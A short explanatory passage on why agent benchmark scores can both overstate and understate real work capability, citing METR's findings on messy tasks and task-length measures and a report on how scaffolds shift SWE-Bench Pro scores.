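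Rising scores may overstate progress on real work, partly because of how researchers choose tasks. A benchmark needs clear instructions and an easy way to check the result, and developers can use the same kind of check to reward a model in training. METR notes that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and also did worse when METR judged the whole result instead of running tests. METR also measures task length by how long people new to the material take, so someone who knows a project well might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

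Ho gives email as an example. In 2025, models could already write a plausible message faster than any person, but they often lacked the earlier conversation or didn't know what the sender wanted. A test that gives the model complete instructions would leave out that difficulty.

Published scores may also understate what agents can do if they come from old models, broken tasks or weak scaffolds. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT models consistently scored higher in OpenAI's Codex than in the plain Terminus 2 scaffold, with a gap of 25% for GPT-5. The choice of scaffold can also reverse a ranking. In Terminus 2, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, but their developers had reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 53.4% for Opus 4.6.

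A benchmark score can both understate and overstate what the same agent can do at work. A better scaffold or a newer model can quickly make an old score obsolete, so a low score is weak evidence that agents can't do a job. The overstatement is harder to correct because rerunning the test doesn't add the colleagues, background knowledge or review it lacks. METR suggests comparing how long people and agents take to produce a finished code change, including the rounds of review and correction that its study left out.
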